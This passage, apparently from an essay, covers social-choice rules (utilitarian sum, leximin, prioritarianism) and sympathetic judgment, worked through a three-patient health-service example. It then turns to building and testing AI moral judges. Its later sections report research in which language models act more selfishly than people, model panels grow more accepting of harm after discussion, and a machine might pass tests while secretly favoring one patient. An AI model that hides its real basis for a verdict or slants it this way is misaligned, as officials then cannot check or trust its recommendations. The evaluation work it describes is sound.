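- If two patients always beat one, we get that cycle.
- If one patient always beats two, the cycle runs the other way.
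- If one against two is always a tie, imagine a slightly improved version of Y that everyone prefers to Y, but that changes nobody's preference between Y and X. Both versions tie with X, so they must be equally good, even though everyone prefers one of them.

We could instead let other options affect how we rank two programs, as relative utilitarianism does. But Baccelli (2022) argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that this amounts to allowing some comparisons between people after all. That seems right here, because scoring each person's options from 0 to 1 treats the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone.

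### Levels or units

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, show how much depends on the kind of comparison a judge can make. They discuss five axioms that the utilitarian sum and leximin both satisfy:

- **Independence.** The ranking of two options depends only on everyone's welfare under those two.
- **Strong Pareto.** An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.
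- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which person has which level of welfare.
- **Separability.** People who fare equally well under every option don't affect the ranking.
- **Minimal equity.** The rule is not leximax, the mirror image of leximin, which ranks options by the best-off person first.

The two rules share five axioms and differ only in a sixth, which specifies how we may change the figures without changing the information in them. The six axioms imply leximin if the judge can compare levels but not gains, and the utilitarian sum if she can compare gains but not levels. The proof for the utilitarian sum needs only the sixth axiom and the first three shared ones.

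The health service's figures show why the rules need different information. Taking the square root of every figure doesn't change who is better off than whom, so a judge who knows only levels can't tell the original figures from their square roots. She can't use the sum, because X has the highest sum on the original figures and Y has the highest on the square roots. Leximin ranks Z first in both cases, so she can use it.

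Conversely, a judge who knows only gains and losses can apply the sum but not leximin. Adding 20 to each of Ben's figures changes no one's gains or losses, and X still has the largest sum. But Chidi becomes the worst off under every program, so the leximin choice changes from Z to Y.

### From extended sympathy to leximin

Arrow called level comparisons between people "extended sympathy". In a 1978 paper, translated into Spanish as *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social* (2014), he explains how such judgments lead to leximin, a result he credits to Peter Hammond and Steven Strasnick.

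The argument begins with a case in which only Ana and Ben disagree about two options, and Ben is worse off than Ana under both. A judge who knows only levels can rank their four possible positions, but she can't tell whether Ben would gain a little or a lot. All disputes of this form look the same to her, so she has to settle them all the same way. She can't call them ties, because a slightly improved option would then cause the same trouble as before. So either the worse-off person always wins or the better-off person always does, and minimal equity rules out the second.

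We can extend this to more people one pair at a time. The argument that Z must beat Y starts with the figures under Y, which are 13 for Ana, 2.5 for Ben and 4 for Chidi.

1. Lower Ana to 9 and raise Ben to 2.7. Only these two disagree about the change, and Ben is the worse off, so it is an improvement.
2. Lower Chidi to 3.3 and raise Ben to 2.9. This is an improvement for the same reason.
3. Raise all three, to 10, 3 and 3.4. This is an improvement for everyone, and the result is Z.

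So Z is better than Y, even though Ana loses 3 units and Chidi loses 0.6 so that Ben can gain 0.5. If a million people were in Ana's position, we would need many more steps, but the conclusion would be the same.

Arrow had reservations about this result because level comparisons treat the top and bottom of society symmetrically, so without minimal equity they support leximax just as well. Under leximax, Ana would decide, and she would choose X. Most of us would rather favor Ben, but that preference is an extra premise that doesn't follow from knowing who is better off than whom.

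Arrow also thought that a tiny loss to the worst-off person should sometimes be acceptable if everyone else gains a great deal. If Z gave Ben 2.51 instead of 3, leximin would still rank it above Y. His practical example is saving. We usually expect future generations to be better off than we are, so a rule that favors the worst off forbids investing for them, even if they would gain much more than we would lose. Yet if we add a continuity axiom to exclude such cases, no rule satisfies all the axioms.

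We could keep continuity by giving up separability and weakening strong Pareto, so that an option has to rank higher only if it is better for everyone. Blackorby and Bossert report that a judge who knows only levels must then pick one position in society, such as the bottom, and always side with whoever is in it. In the health service's case, Ben is always at the bottom, Chidi in the middle and Ana at the top, so the judge chooses Z if the position is the bottom, Y if it is the middle and X if it is the top.

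### When the judge can compare both

A fully sympathetic judge would know who is better off and who gains more. Blackorby and Bossert explain that when both comparisons are possible and there are at least three people, the only rules that satisfy the five shared axioms are leximin and those that rank outcomes by the utilitarian sum whenever the sums differ. If we replace minimal equity with continuity, only the utilitarian sum satisfies the axioms.

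This only seems to exclude the square-root rule, because that rule also requires a meaningful zero. If we add 20 to everyone's figures, every level comparison and every gain stays the same, but the sums of square roots become 15.40 for X and 15.39 for Y, so X now wins. Someone who adds square roots therefore has to say what kind of life counts as zero.

Another prioritarian family, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, requires no fixed zero point for welfare, but its choices depend on the size of the unit. One rule in this family adds up e^(−u) across people, where u is each person's welfare, and chooses the option with the smallest total. It selects Z on the common-scale figures, Y if we divide them all by ten, and X if we divide them all by a hundred.

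A compromise between the sum and the worst-off person's welfare avoids both problems. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* discusses a rule that takes a weighted average of mean welfare and the lowest individual welfare. With equal weights, X scores 4.33, Y scores 4.5 and Z scores 4.23, so Y wins. But the rule violates separability, because someone the choice doesn't affect can change the verdict. Suppose there is a fourth patient whose welfare is 1 whichever program the service funds. The lowest figure is then the same for all three programs, so the mean decides and X wins.

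Officials can use these results to see what their evidence can support. If they know only who is worse off than whom, they can't claim to have chosen the program that does the most good. But a lack of information is a poor reason to adopt a moral principle. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that anyone who accepts comparisons between people should compare only levels of welfare. If a judge who used leximin later learned how much Ana and Chidi would lose under Z, she would need a moral reason to ignore it.

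### Treating many people as one

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) thinks the utilitarian sum comes from a mistaken picture of sympathy. In this picture, an impartial spectator imagines herself in each person's place in turn and feels their pleasures and pains as her own. The pains cancel some of the pleasures, and the strength of her approval matches what is left. She chooses for society as a single person would choose for herself.

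A person can reasonably accept a painful treatment now to be healthier later, because she gets both the pain and the benefit. But if the service picks X instead of Y, Ben and Chidi bear a loss and Ana gets the benefit. Rawls says utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons" because it treats the three of them as one person. A spectator of this kind must also count any pleasure people take in discriminating against others, and can object to the discrimination only if it reduces the total.

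Rawls doesn't think every ideal observer has to be a utilitarian. Firth's definition, for example, specifies too little about what moves the observer for us to derive any principle from it, so she might approve of Rawls's own principles of justice. She becomes a utilitarian if we add perfect sympathy and let the net balance of her sympathetic feelings determine what she approves of.

One utilitarian reply comes from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, whom Rawls quotes. If it is rational to choose the pain of a visit to the dentist to avoid a toothache, Smart asks, why isn't it rational to choose a similar pain for Jones when only that will spare Robinson a toothache? This is a good challenge to anyone who thinks the answer is obvious, but it doesn't address compensation, because Jones, unlike the dentist's patient, gets nothing in return for his pain.

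Nagel, himself an egalitarian, gives utilitarians a better reply in *The Justification of Equality* (1978). They can hold that more of what is good is better than less, whoever gets it, without starting from one person's choices. Ana's gain doesn't compensate Ben, but that matters only if we already have some reason not to add gains and losses across people.

Nagel also discusses Derek Parfit's reply that utilitarians might be dissolving each person into a series of experiences instead of fusing many people into one. If I am only loosely connected to myself in thirty years, the boundary between my life and yours may matter less. Nagel answers that concern for equality doesn't depend on what holds a life together over time, because two people in pain at the same moment are still two people.

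The objection also applies less directly to Harsanyi's observer, who expects to live one of the lives, not all of them. Rawls recognizes this difference and instead criticizes the observer's reasoning about probabilities.

Rawls has shown that sympathy with everyone doesn't prove that we should add up their welfare, but he hasn't shown that adding is wrong. The charge also applies to the square-root rule, which, like the simple sum, sets many people's gains against one person's loss. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross describes a vast number of people with fairly minor headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. For a consequentialist, he explains, whether the killing is permissible depends on which outcome is better overall. Suppose death would take the victim from 16 to 0, and ending the headaches would raise each sufferer from 15.99 to 16. If we add welfare,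 the headaches outweigh the death once there are more than 1,600 of them. Adding square roots gives priority to the worse off, but only doubles that number to about 3,200.

Many people think that no number of headaches could justify the killing, yet we accept some trade-offs of this sort. A higher speed limit saves many drivers a few minutes and causes some deaths, and hardly anyone wants all traffic to move at walking pace. But most drivers share both the risk and the benefit, whereas the innocent person gains nothing. This difference gives some support to Rawls's emphasis on compensation, but it is far from showing that we may never add up gains and losses across people.

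### Sympathizing with one person at a time

Rawls thinks that if the judge mustn't merge everyone's desires, her sympathy doesn't settle what she should do. Someone who loves several people wants what is good for each, and when their claims conflict, benevolence is "at sea". He considers Nagel's idea that she should choose as if she were about to split into all the people affected, each with a separate life and separate memories. Rawls thinks this makes his own principles more plausible than the utilitarian one, but he admits it still isn't clear what she would choose.

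Nagel proposes that she look at each outcome from each person's point of view separately. When interests conflict, no outcome is fully acceptable to everyone, but she can look for the one least unacceptable to the person with the most reason to object to it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has a related theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks which rules nobody could reasonably reject and imagines people who know who they are and want to reach an agreement, so he needs no veil of ignorance. Steuwer likewise argues in *One by One* that respecting the separateness of persons requires considering each person's point of view separately.

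With this method, we compare people in pairs. Nagel imagines a parent with two children, the first healthy and happy, the second with a painful handicap. The family can move to an expensive city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a pleasant suburb, where the first would flourish. The first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Nagel still thinks it more urgent to help the second child, because that child is worse off, though he allows that other considerations could outweigh this. He thinks the second child's claim would be just as urgent if there were another healthy child who would also prefer the suburb.

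In the health service example, we can say a patient has a complaint against a program if another would be better for them. The table shows three ways of finding the strongest complaint against each program.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss of welfare | **1** (Ben and Chidi) | 2 (Ana) | 5 (Ana) |
| Largest loss in square roots | 0.32 (Ben) | **0.27** (Ana) | 0.71 (Ana) |
| Worst-off person with a complaint | Ben, at 2 | Ben, at 2.5 | **Chidi, at 3.4** |

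If only the size of a loss matters, X is the least objectionable program. If losses also matter more to people who are worse off, Y is the least objectionable on the square-root measure. If the worse-off person's complaint always takes priority, Z is. The judge faces the same choice as before, but now has to choose how to measure complaints. Nagel finds the last measure implausible in its pure form, because a large improvement for someone a little better off can be more urgent than a tiny improvement for someone at the bottom.

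Comparing complaints does change how the number of people counts. If a second patient were in the same position as Chidi, Y's total would exceed X's, 23.5 to 23. On the first measure of complaints, X would still be chosen, because the extra patient would not make any individual's complaint larger. X would be chosen even if there were a thousand such patients, each losing 1 unit so that Ana could avoid losing 2.

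That is hard to accept, and Nagel agrees that no plausible theory can ignore numbers completely. He finds it very difficult to believe that people facing severe hardship take priority no matter how many others face hardship that is only somewhat less severe. John Taurek was willing to ignore numbers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lifeguard can save either one person or five, and Taurek would have her toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon tried to avoid this conclusion without adding up welfare. He argued that if one life balances another, an additional person on the larger side can object that a coin toss treats the case as if she weren't there. This argument works when everyone faces the same loss, but it doesn't support favoring a thousand people who would each lose half as much as Ana.

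Nagel thinks his method makes better use of sympathy, rather than just adding another rule, because it follows from the way we come to care about other people. We put ourselves in each person's place separately, so we end up with a separate concern for each of them and no single concern for the total. This is a convincing description of sympathy. A parent who loves two children worries about each child, not about the sum of their happiness.

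But separate concerns don't determine which program to choose. The parent still has to decide what to do when she can't satisfy both, and "minimize the strongest complaint" is as much a rule as "maximize the total". The one-by-one method's main advantage is to make clear whom the judge has to answer. If she chooses X, she should be able to explain to Ben why his loss is acceptable, and "the total is higher" is a weak explanation unless Ben has some reason to care about the total.

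### Choosing without knowing one's place

Since the arguments don't single out one rule, we might ask which rule people choose when they can't favor themselves. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer describe experiments in which groups of five students had to agree on a principle for distributing income. Their options were to maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. They knew the experimenters would later assign each of them an income class at random and pay them accordingly. More than three-quarters of the groups chose to maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose to maximize the lowest income.

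This is evidence against the idea that people who don't know their place will focus only on the worst outcome. But the groups also had to decide how high the minimum should be, and for the health service that would determine which program is chosen. With a minimum of 2, the principle selects X. With 2.5 it selects Y, and with 3 only Z is left.

The results also don't show that the students rejected utilitarianism. They were choosing between distributions of money, and an extra dollar usually does more for someone who is poor. A group that wanted the highest average *welfare* might therefore have guaranteed a minimum income too, or its members may just have been cautious about their own pay.

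In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Huang, Greene and Bazerman applied the veil to specific dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In one dilemma, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing one person to his death. Some participants first considered what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of the six. They were then more likely than a control group to approve of the push. The exercise had similar effects on judgments about medical care and self-driving cars, and on real donations to charity.

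These experiments suggest that imagining an equal chance of being anyone affected makes people more willing to choose the greater good. The trolley case can't help us choose between adding and leximin, because both rules favor pushing. Somebody dies either way, so the worst-off person is equally badly off. Under leximin we then compare the next worst-off person, who survives only if the one person is pushed. The veil probably weakened people's resistance to harming one person to help others.

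*Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the choice between rules. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group in which some members were better placed than others. The assistant could either maximize the group's total or give priority to the worst-off member. In one version, the group was harvesting trees in a computer game. Participants who didn't know their own position chose priority for the worst-off more often than those who did, and they more often mentioned fairness when explaining their choice. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning how it would affect them.

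This need not conflict with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results, because their students could choose a compromise, while Weidinger and colleagues offered only the two extremes. Someone who wants a decent minimum and a high average might well choose priority for the worst-off if the only alternative is to ignore distribution.

The participants lacked information about themselves, or pretended to. None of them needed to understand what a low income or a poor harvest is like for someone else, so we learn more from the experiments about ignorance than about sympathy. A health service could still learn from a similar exercise with its own patients. If nearly all of them chose the same rule without knowing their own place, and accepted it after learning how it affected them, officials would have a good reason to use it, though the agreement wouldn't prove the rule right.

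## Building and testing a machine judge

Anyone building a machine to help the health service make decisions has to settle how much of its work the officials will be able to check. Most proposals follow one of three designs.

| Design | What officials can inspect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One system answers as the observer | The verdict and the reasons offered for it | Whose welfare counted, on what scale and by which rule |
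| One system speaks for each stakeholder, then applies a stated rule | Each person's figures and the rule | Why one person's figures are comparable with another's |
| Several agents discuss the case | The transcript | Which arguments changed the verdict, and how much each person counted |

### One system that answers as the observer

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that would give people moral advice, much as an app finds them a cheap restaurant nearby. A user who cares about animals would tell the advisor that, and it would look for restaurants that serve only humanely raised meat. If she couldn't state her principles, it could question her about particular cases and work them out from her answers.

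The advisor keeps several of the traits on Firth's list. It is dispassionate, and it is consistent in that the same principles and facts always produce the same advice. But working software can't be omniscient, so Giubilini and Savulescu select the relevant facts according to the user's values. The advice takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so the advisor, unlike Firth's observer, isn't absolutist.

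The advisor is also disinterested "unless specifically instructed" to favor someone, whereas Firth's observer took nobody's side. If Ana tells the advisor that she cares mainly about her own treatment, it will recommend program X, and Ben's illness will affect the advice only as much as Ana wants it to. Ben could ask his own copy about the same decision and be told to support Z.

Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of moral experts set basic limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal, to stop people from using the advisor for bad ends. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that any such limits privilege some moral principles over others. Even "avoid racial discrimination" could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses. They also doubt that users have one stable set of values to enter, because people's priorities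 shift with the situation and with how they look at it. Giubilini and Savulescu could reply that surprising advice will prompt users to rethink their principles. The advisor would then be a useful aid to a user's conscience, but it still couldn't judge fairly between two people.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe something closer to a judge. Their example is a transplant surgeon who is woken at 3 a.m. and has a few minutes to decide which patient gets a kidney. To help him, they would:

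1. Ask the public and medical staff which facts about patients should and shouldn't matter. In early surveys, nearly everyone accepted urgency and time on the waiting list and most rejected race and wealth, but people disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependents.
2. Show people pairs of patients for whom these considerations conflict, and record their choices.
3. Train a model to predict each person's choices.
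4. Correct the predictions for ignorance, confusion and bias, for example by measuring how people's choices change when they learn more.

The corrected model stands in for an ideal observer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat its verdicts as evidence of what is right and want the surgeon to make the final decision. Because the model uses considerations that people recognize, the surgeon can also see why it favors one patient over another.

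But the model predicts the opinions of people judging the patients, not how the patients' lives would go. How much one patient's gain counts against another's depends on the weights those people give to age, urgency and so on. Even well-informed, unbiased people may weigh these differently. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note several ways to combine the individual models and leave open which is best.

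Neuman would ask a language model directly, without giving it any identity. He offers four explanations of why its answers might sound impartial:

- It really does reason as Rawls recommends, ignoring who people are and protecting basic liberties and the worst off.
- It averages the opinions in its training text.
- It repeats the norms of the educated, English-speaking professionals who wrote much of that text.
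- Its developers rewarded talk of fairness and inclusion during post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text.

Any of these could produce the same eloquent paragraph in favor of helping Ben. Neuman suggests comparing models before and after post-training. If a model sounds impartial only after post-training, the tone probably comes from its developers. In the abstract he promises data comparing people with both kinds of model, but the paper reports no results. So the "view from everywhere" is still a hypothesis, though he proposes some good ways to test it.

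### One system that speaks for each stakeholder

A builder can have the system work out what each person wants and then apply a rule that everyone can read, instead of asking it for a verdict. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest AI systems should aim for what the people affected would agree to if they could bargain under ideal conditions. Since real negotiations are slow, a system could follow established rules in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation when a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

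One way to define the best agreement, due to the mathematician John Nash, is to multiply together everyone's gains and choose the option with the largest product:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

Here Δuᵢ(x) is how much better off person i is under x than without an agreement. Suppose each patient would be as badly off without an agreement as under their worst program. Y then scores 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, while X and Z score 0 because each leaves someone with no gain.

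This rule doesn't need a common scale. If we multiply all of Ana's figures by 100, every program's score becomes 100 times as large, so Y still wins. But for the same reason, the rule doesn't account for how much Ana has at stake compared with Ben.

The result also depends on what would happen without an agreement. If Ana, Ben and Chidi would then be at 4, 2 and 1, Y scores 9 × 0.5 × 3 = 13.5 and Z scores 6 × 1 × 2.4 = 14.4, so Z wins. In a negotiation, people who would do well without a deal can hold out for more, but that seems a poor reason for a sympathetic judge to favor them.

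Levine and colleagues tested simulated bargaining on 240 cases in which an AI agent might break a rule, for example by opening a coworker's protected file when the coworker can't be reached. In the hard half of the cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to simulate a negotiation gave almost all the expected answers but wrote the most text. Models told to follow rules did much worse on the hard cases. When models first chose between the two methods, they still did well and wrote less than when they always negotiated.

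The researchers wrote the expected answers themselves, based on what the parties would agree to. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow the method, but it doesn't show whether the method gives the right verdicts. The hard cases also had a solution that was good for everyone, which made them easier in that respect than the health service's.

A model that speaks for a patient may also be more selfish than the patient. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models and 150 people the same questions about dividing pirate treasure. In some questions, the respondent could keep their share or swap it with another pirate's. People sometimes accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, while the models almost never did. A model speaking for Ana might therefore refuse a sacrifice that she would make.

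### Several agents that deliberate

A builder can also have several agents work on a case together. In *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023), the agents represent moral theories instead of stakeholders. A utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges acts by moral rules) and a virtue ethicist each draft an answer, and the others amend it in turn. Each agent then scores the final versions from 0 to 1. The scores are weighted by how plausible the builder finds each theory, and the answer with the highest total wins. The rule is explicit, but adding the scores assumes that a 0.6 from the utilitarian means as much as a 0.6 from the deontologist.

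Other systems let the agents talk until they reach a shared view. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that discussion changed the verdicts of copies of the same model, even though the copies had the same knowledge. They gave six models moral dilemmas and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model answered alone and in groups of two or three copies, which discussed the case for six rounds and then reflected privately.

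The groups were more willing to break the rule. With all the models pooled, the shift was 0.31 on a log-odds scale, so the odds of a rating above any given point were about 36 percent higher in groups. For "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to his death to save five, the shift was 0.594, or about 81 percent higher odds. Ratings did not change significantly for dilemmas with less direct harm, such as whether to flip a switch.

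A utilitarian cares equally about everyone and is willing to harm some people to help others. Keshmirian and colleagues used a questionnaire that measures these two attitudes separately. The table gives the shift from solo to group answers for each model.

| Model | Breaking a rule for the greater good | Equal concern for everyone | Harming some to help others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | −0.27 | 3.35 |
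| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (groups of three only) | −1.15 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | −0.23 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | −0.77 | 2.61 |

Five of the six models became significantly more willing to accept harm. The paper's text reports that equal concern increased overall, but five of the six estimates in its table are negative and the sixth is positive but tiny. We therefore can't safely conclude that discussion made the models more sympathetic to everyone.

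These are fairly old models, and newer ones may behave differently. Part of the shift may come from going over a case six times rather than from hearing another agent's arguments. Human groups shift in the same direction too. Even so, if a panel of copies recommended X after one copy alone had recommended Y, nothing about Ana, Ben or Chidi would have changed. Officials who use such a panel should record each agent's verdict before the discussion starts, and ask for an explanation if the group's verdict differs.

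### Swapping identities and inventing groups

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Three-quarters of them compared the models' answers with a reference, such as the judgments of experts or the public. Such comparisons don't help much with X, Y and Z, about which reasonable people disagree. But the service could still test any of these machines by changing one feature of a case and checking whether the verdict changes when it should.

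The simplest test is to swap people's identities but not their circumstances. If Ana and Ben exchange names, sexes and religions but keep their health and welfare figures, the machine should choose the same program. Neuman would also vary the judge's identity by telling the model it is rich or poor, or an employer or a worker.

If the machine passes, those labels didn't affect its verdict in those cases, but it might still be biased in less direct ways. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that a postal code can reveal a patient's race or wealth, so they would also compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients get a kidney. Passing also wouldn't show that the machine has any concern for the patients, since a machine that always chose the first program on the list would pass too.

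Familiar group names also call up common opinions about those groups. Neuman therefore suggests inventing groups called the Orins, the Belans and the Taves, and giving each a size, an income, a state of health and so on. If the verdict changes when the same groups get real names, the machine is responding to what it associates with the names. In another version, a historically dominant group is now the worst off. A machine that gives weight to disadvantage should help whoever is disadvantaged now, unless the group's history still affects its members' opportunities.

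A pass would show that the machine can apply a principle to a tidy description, but not that it understands what being a Tave is like or would notice the Taves in a real file. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper in which a model had to pick out the morally relevant facts from raw information. In nearly all the others, someone had already picked out those facts for the model.

### Changing what the judge knows about her chances

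Neuman's next test compares a veil of ignorance that leaves out the odds with one that states them. Suppose there are 80 Orins and 20 Taves. Under policy A, every Orin has a welfare of 10 and every Tave a welfare of 2. Under policy B, every Orin has 8 and every Tave has 6.

| What the judge is told | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of being each person | **8.4** | 7.6 |
| Equal chance of belonging to each group | 6 | **7** |

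A machine that maximizes expected welfare should switch from A to B when the odds change, while one that gives priority to the worst off should choose B both times. If we then leave the odds unstated, a machine's choice is a clue to the odds it uses by default.

A model that passes this test responds to the odds as a stated rule requires, not just to the word "fair". Passing doesn't show that the rule is right. Harsanyi and Rawls would want different answers, and a model trained on the writing of both may be able to imitate either.

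### Comparing what is right with what the model would do

We can also ask a machine both what is right and what it would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models with 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each prompt asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether the model itself would report it.

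More than 90 percent of the time, on average, the models answered that reporting was right, and they answered just as often that they would do it. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was close to them. When the culprit in a serious burglary was the witness's best friend, for example, o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people don't do it. So the models predicted that loyalty would make people less likely to report, but it had little effect on their answers about what they themselves would do.

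This match between the models' judgments and their stated choices is somewhat reassuring. But the "choice" was only another answer to a question, and no friend of the model's was at stake. Snoswell and colleagues warn that a model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them. A better test for the health service would be to have the machine allocate a simulated budget over many months, without mentioning ethics to it, and compare its spending with the principles it states when asked.

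### Rewording the question

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three small open models on four scenarios, using three versions of each question for each of three moral theories. They translated the answers into formal logic and looked for conflicting pairs. In the worst scenario, 78 percent of the pairs conflicted. The average was 25 percent for questions based on moral duties and 22 percent for utilitarian ones.

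These figures probably overstate the problem. In the scenario with the worst results, someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. One question describes the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, while another describes telling the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect her. These questions are about different acts and stress different duties, so a sensible person might answer them differently. In one example, the researchers counted two answers as inconsistent because they did "not completely align", which is weaker than a contradiction. With only 36 prompts, a few such cases change the figures a lot.

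Han and colleagues provide clearer evidence that wording matters. The overall pattern of the models' judgments stayed the same when the pirates became siblings or refugees and the treasure became disaster relief. But Han and colleagues also analyzed the reasoning of three models, and it changed with the question. When the models could see everyone's share and had to say whether their own was acceptable, their reasoning was about whether it was proportional or whether they would envy anyone, but when they could swap, it was mainly about their own gain. A machine can therefore pass an identity test and still apply a different standard when an official words the question differently.

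Consistency is worth having, but a machine can be consistent without being accurate. A machine that always recommended the program that was best for Ana would pass every rewording test.

### Varying the scale and the rule

The last test is to change the scale and the rule and see whether the verdict changes. This is easy if the machine reports each person's figures and applies a stated rule. If it only gives verdicts or holds discussions, officials have to put the figures and the rule in the prompt and hope that it uses them.

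Suppose the service finds a fourth program, V, which would put Ana at 14, Ben at 4 and Chidi at 5. V has the highest sum, the highest sum of square roots and the highest minimum. It also wins if we score each person's options from 0 to 1. Only Ana would prefer another program, X, and X would have a larger sum than V only if a unit of her welfare counted more than four times as much as the common scale assumes. The service could recommend V without deciding which of these rules or scales is correct.

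Even so, the figures might be wrong, or the service might have left someone off its list. A rule that nobody tried might also favor X. Leximax does, because it puts the best-off person first.

If X, Y and Z are the only options, the machine's recommendation should change with the rule. If it recommends the same option whatever figures and rule the officials give it, it is choosing on some basis they can't see.
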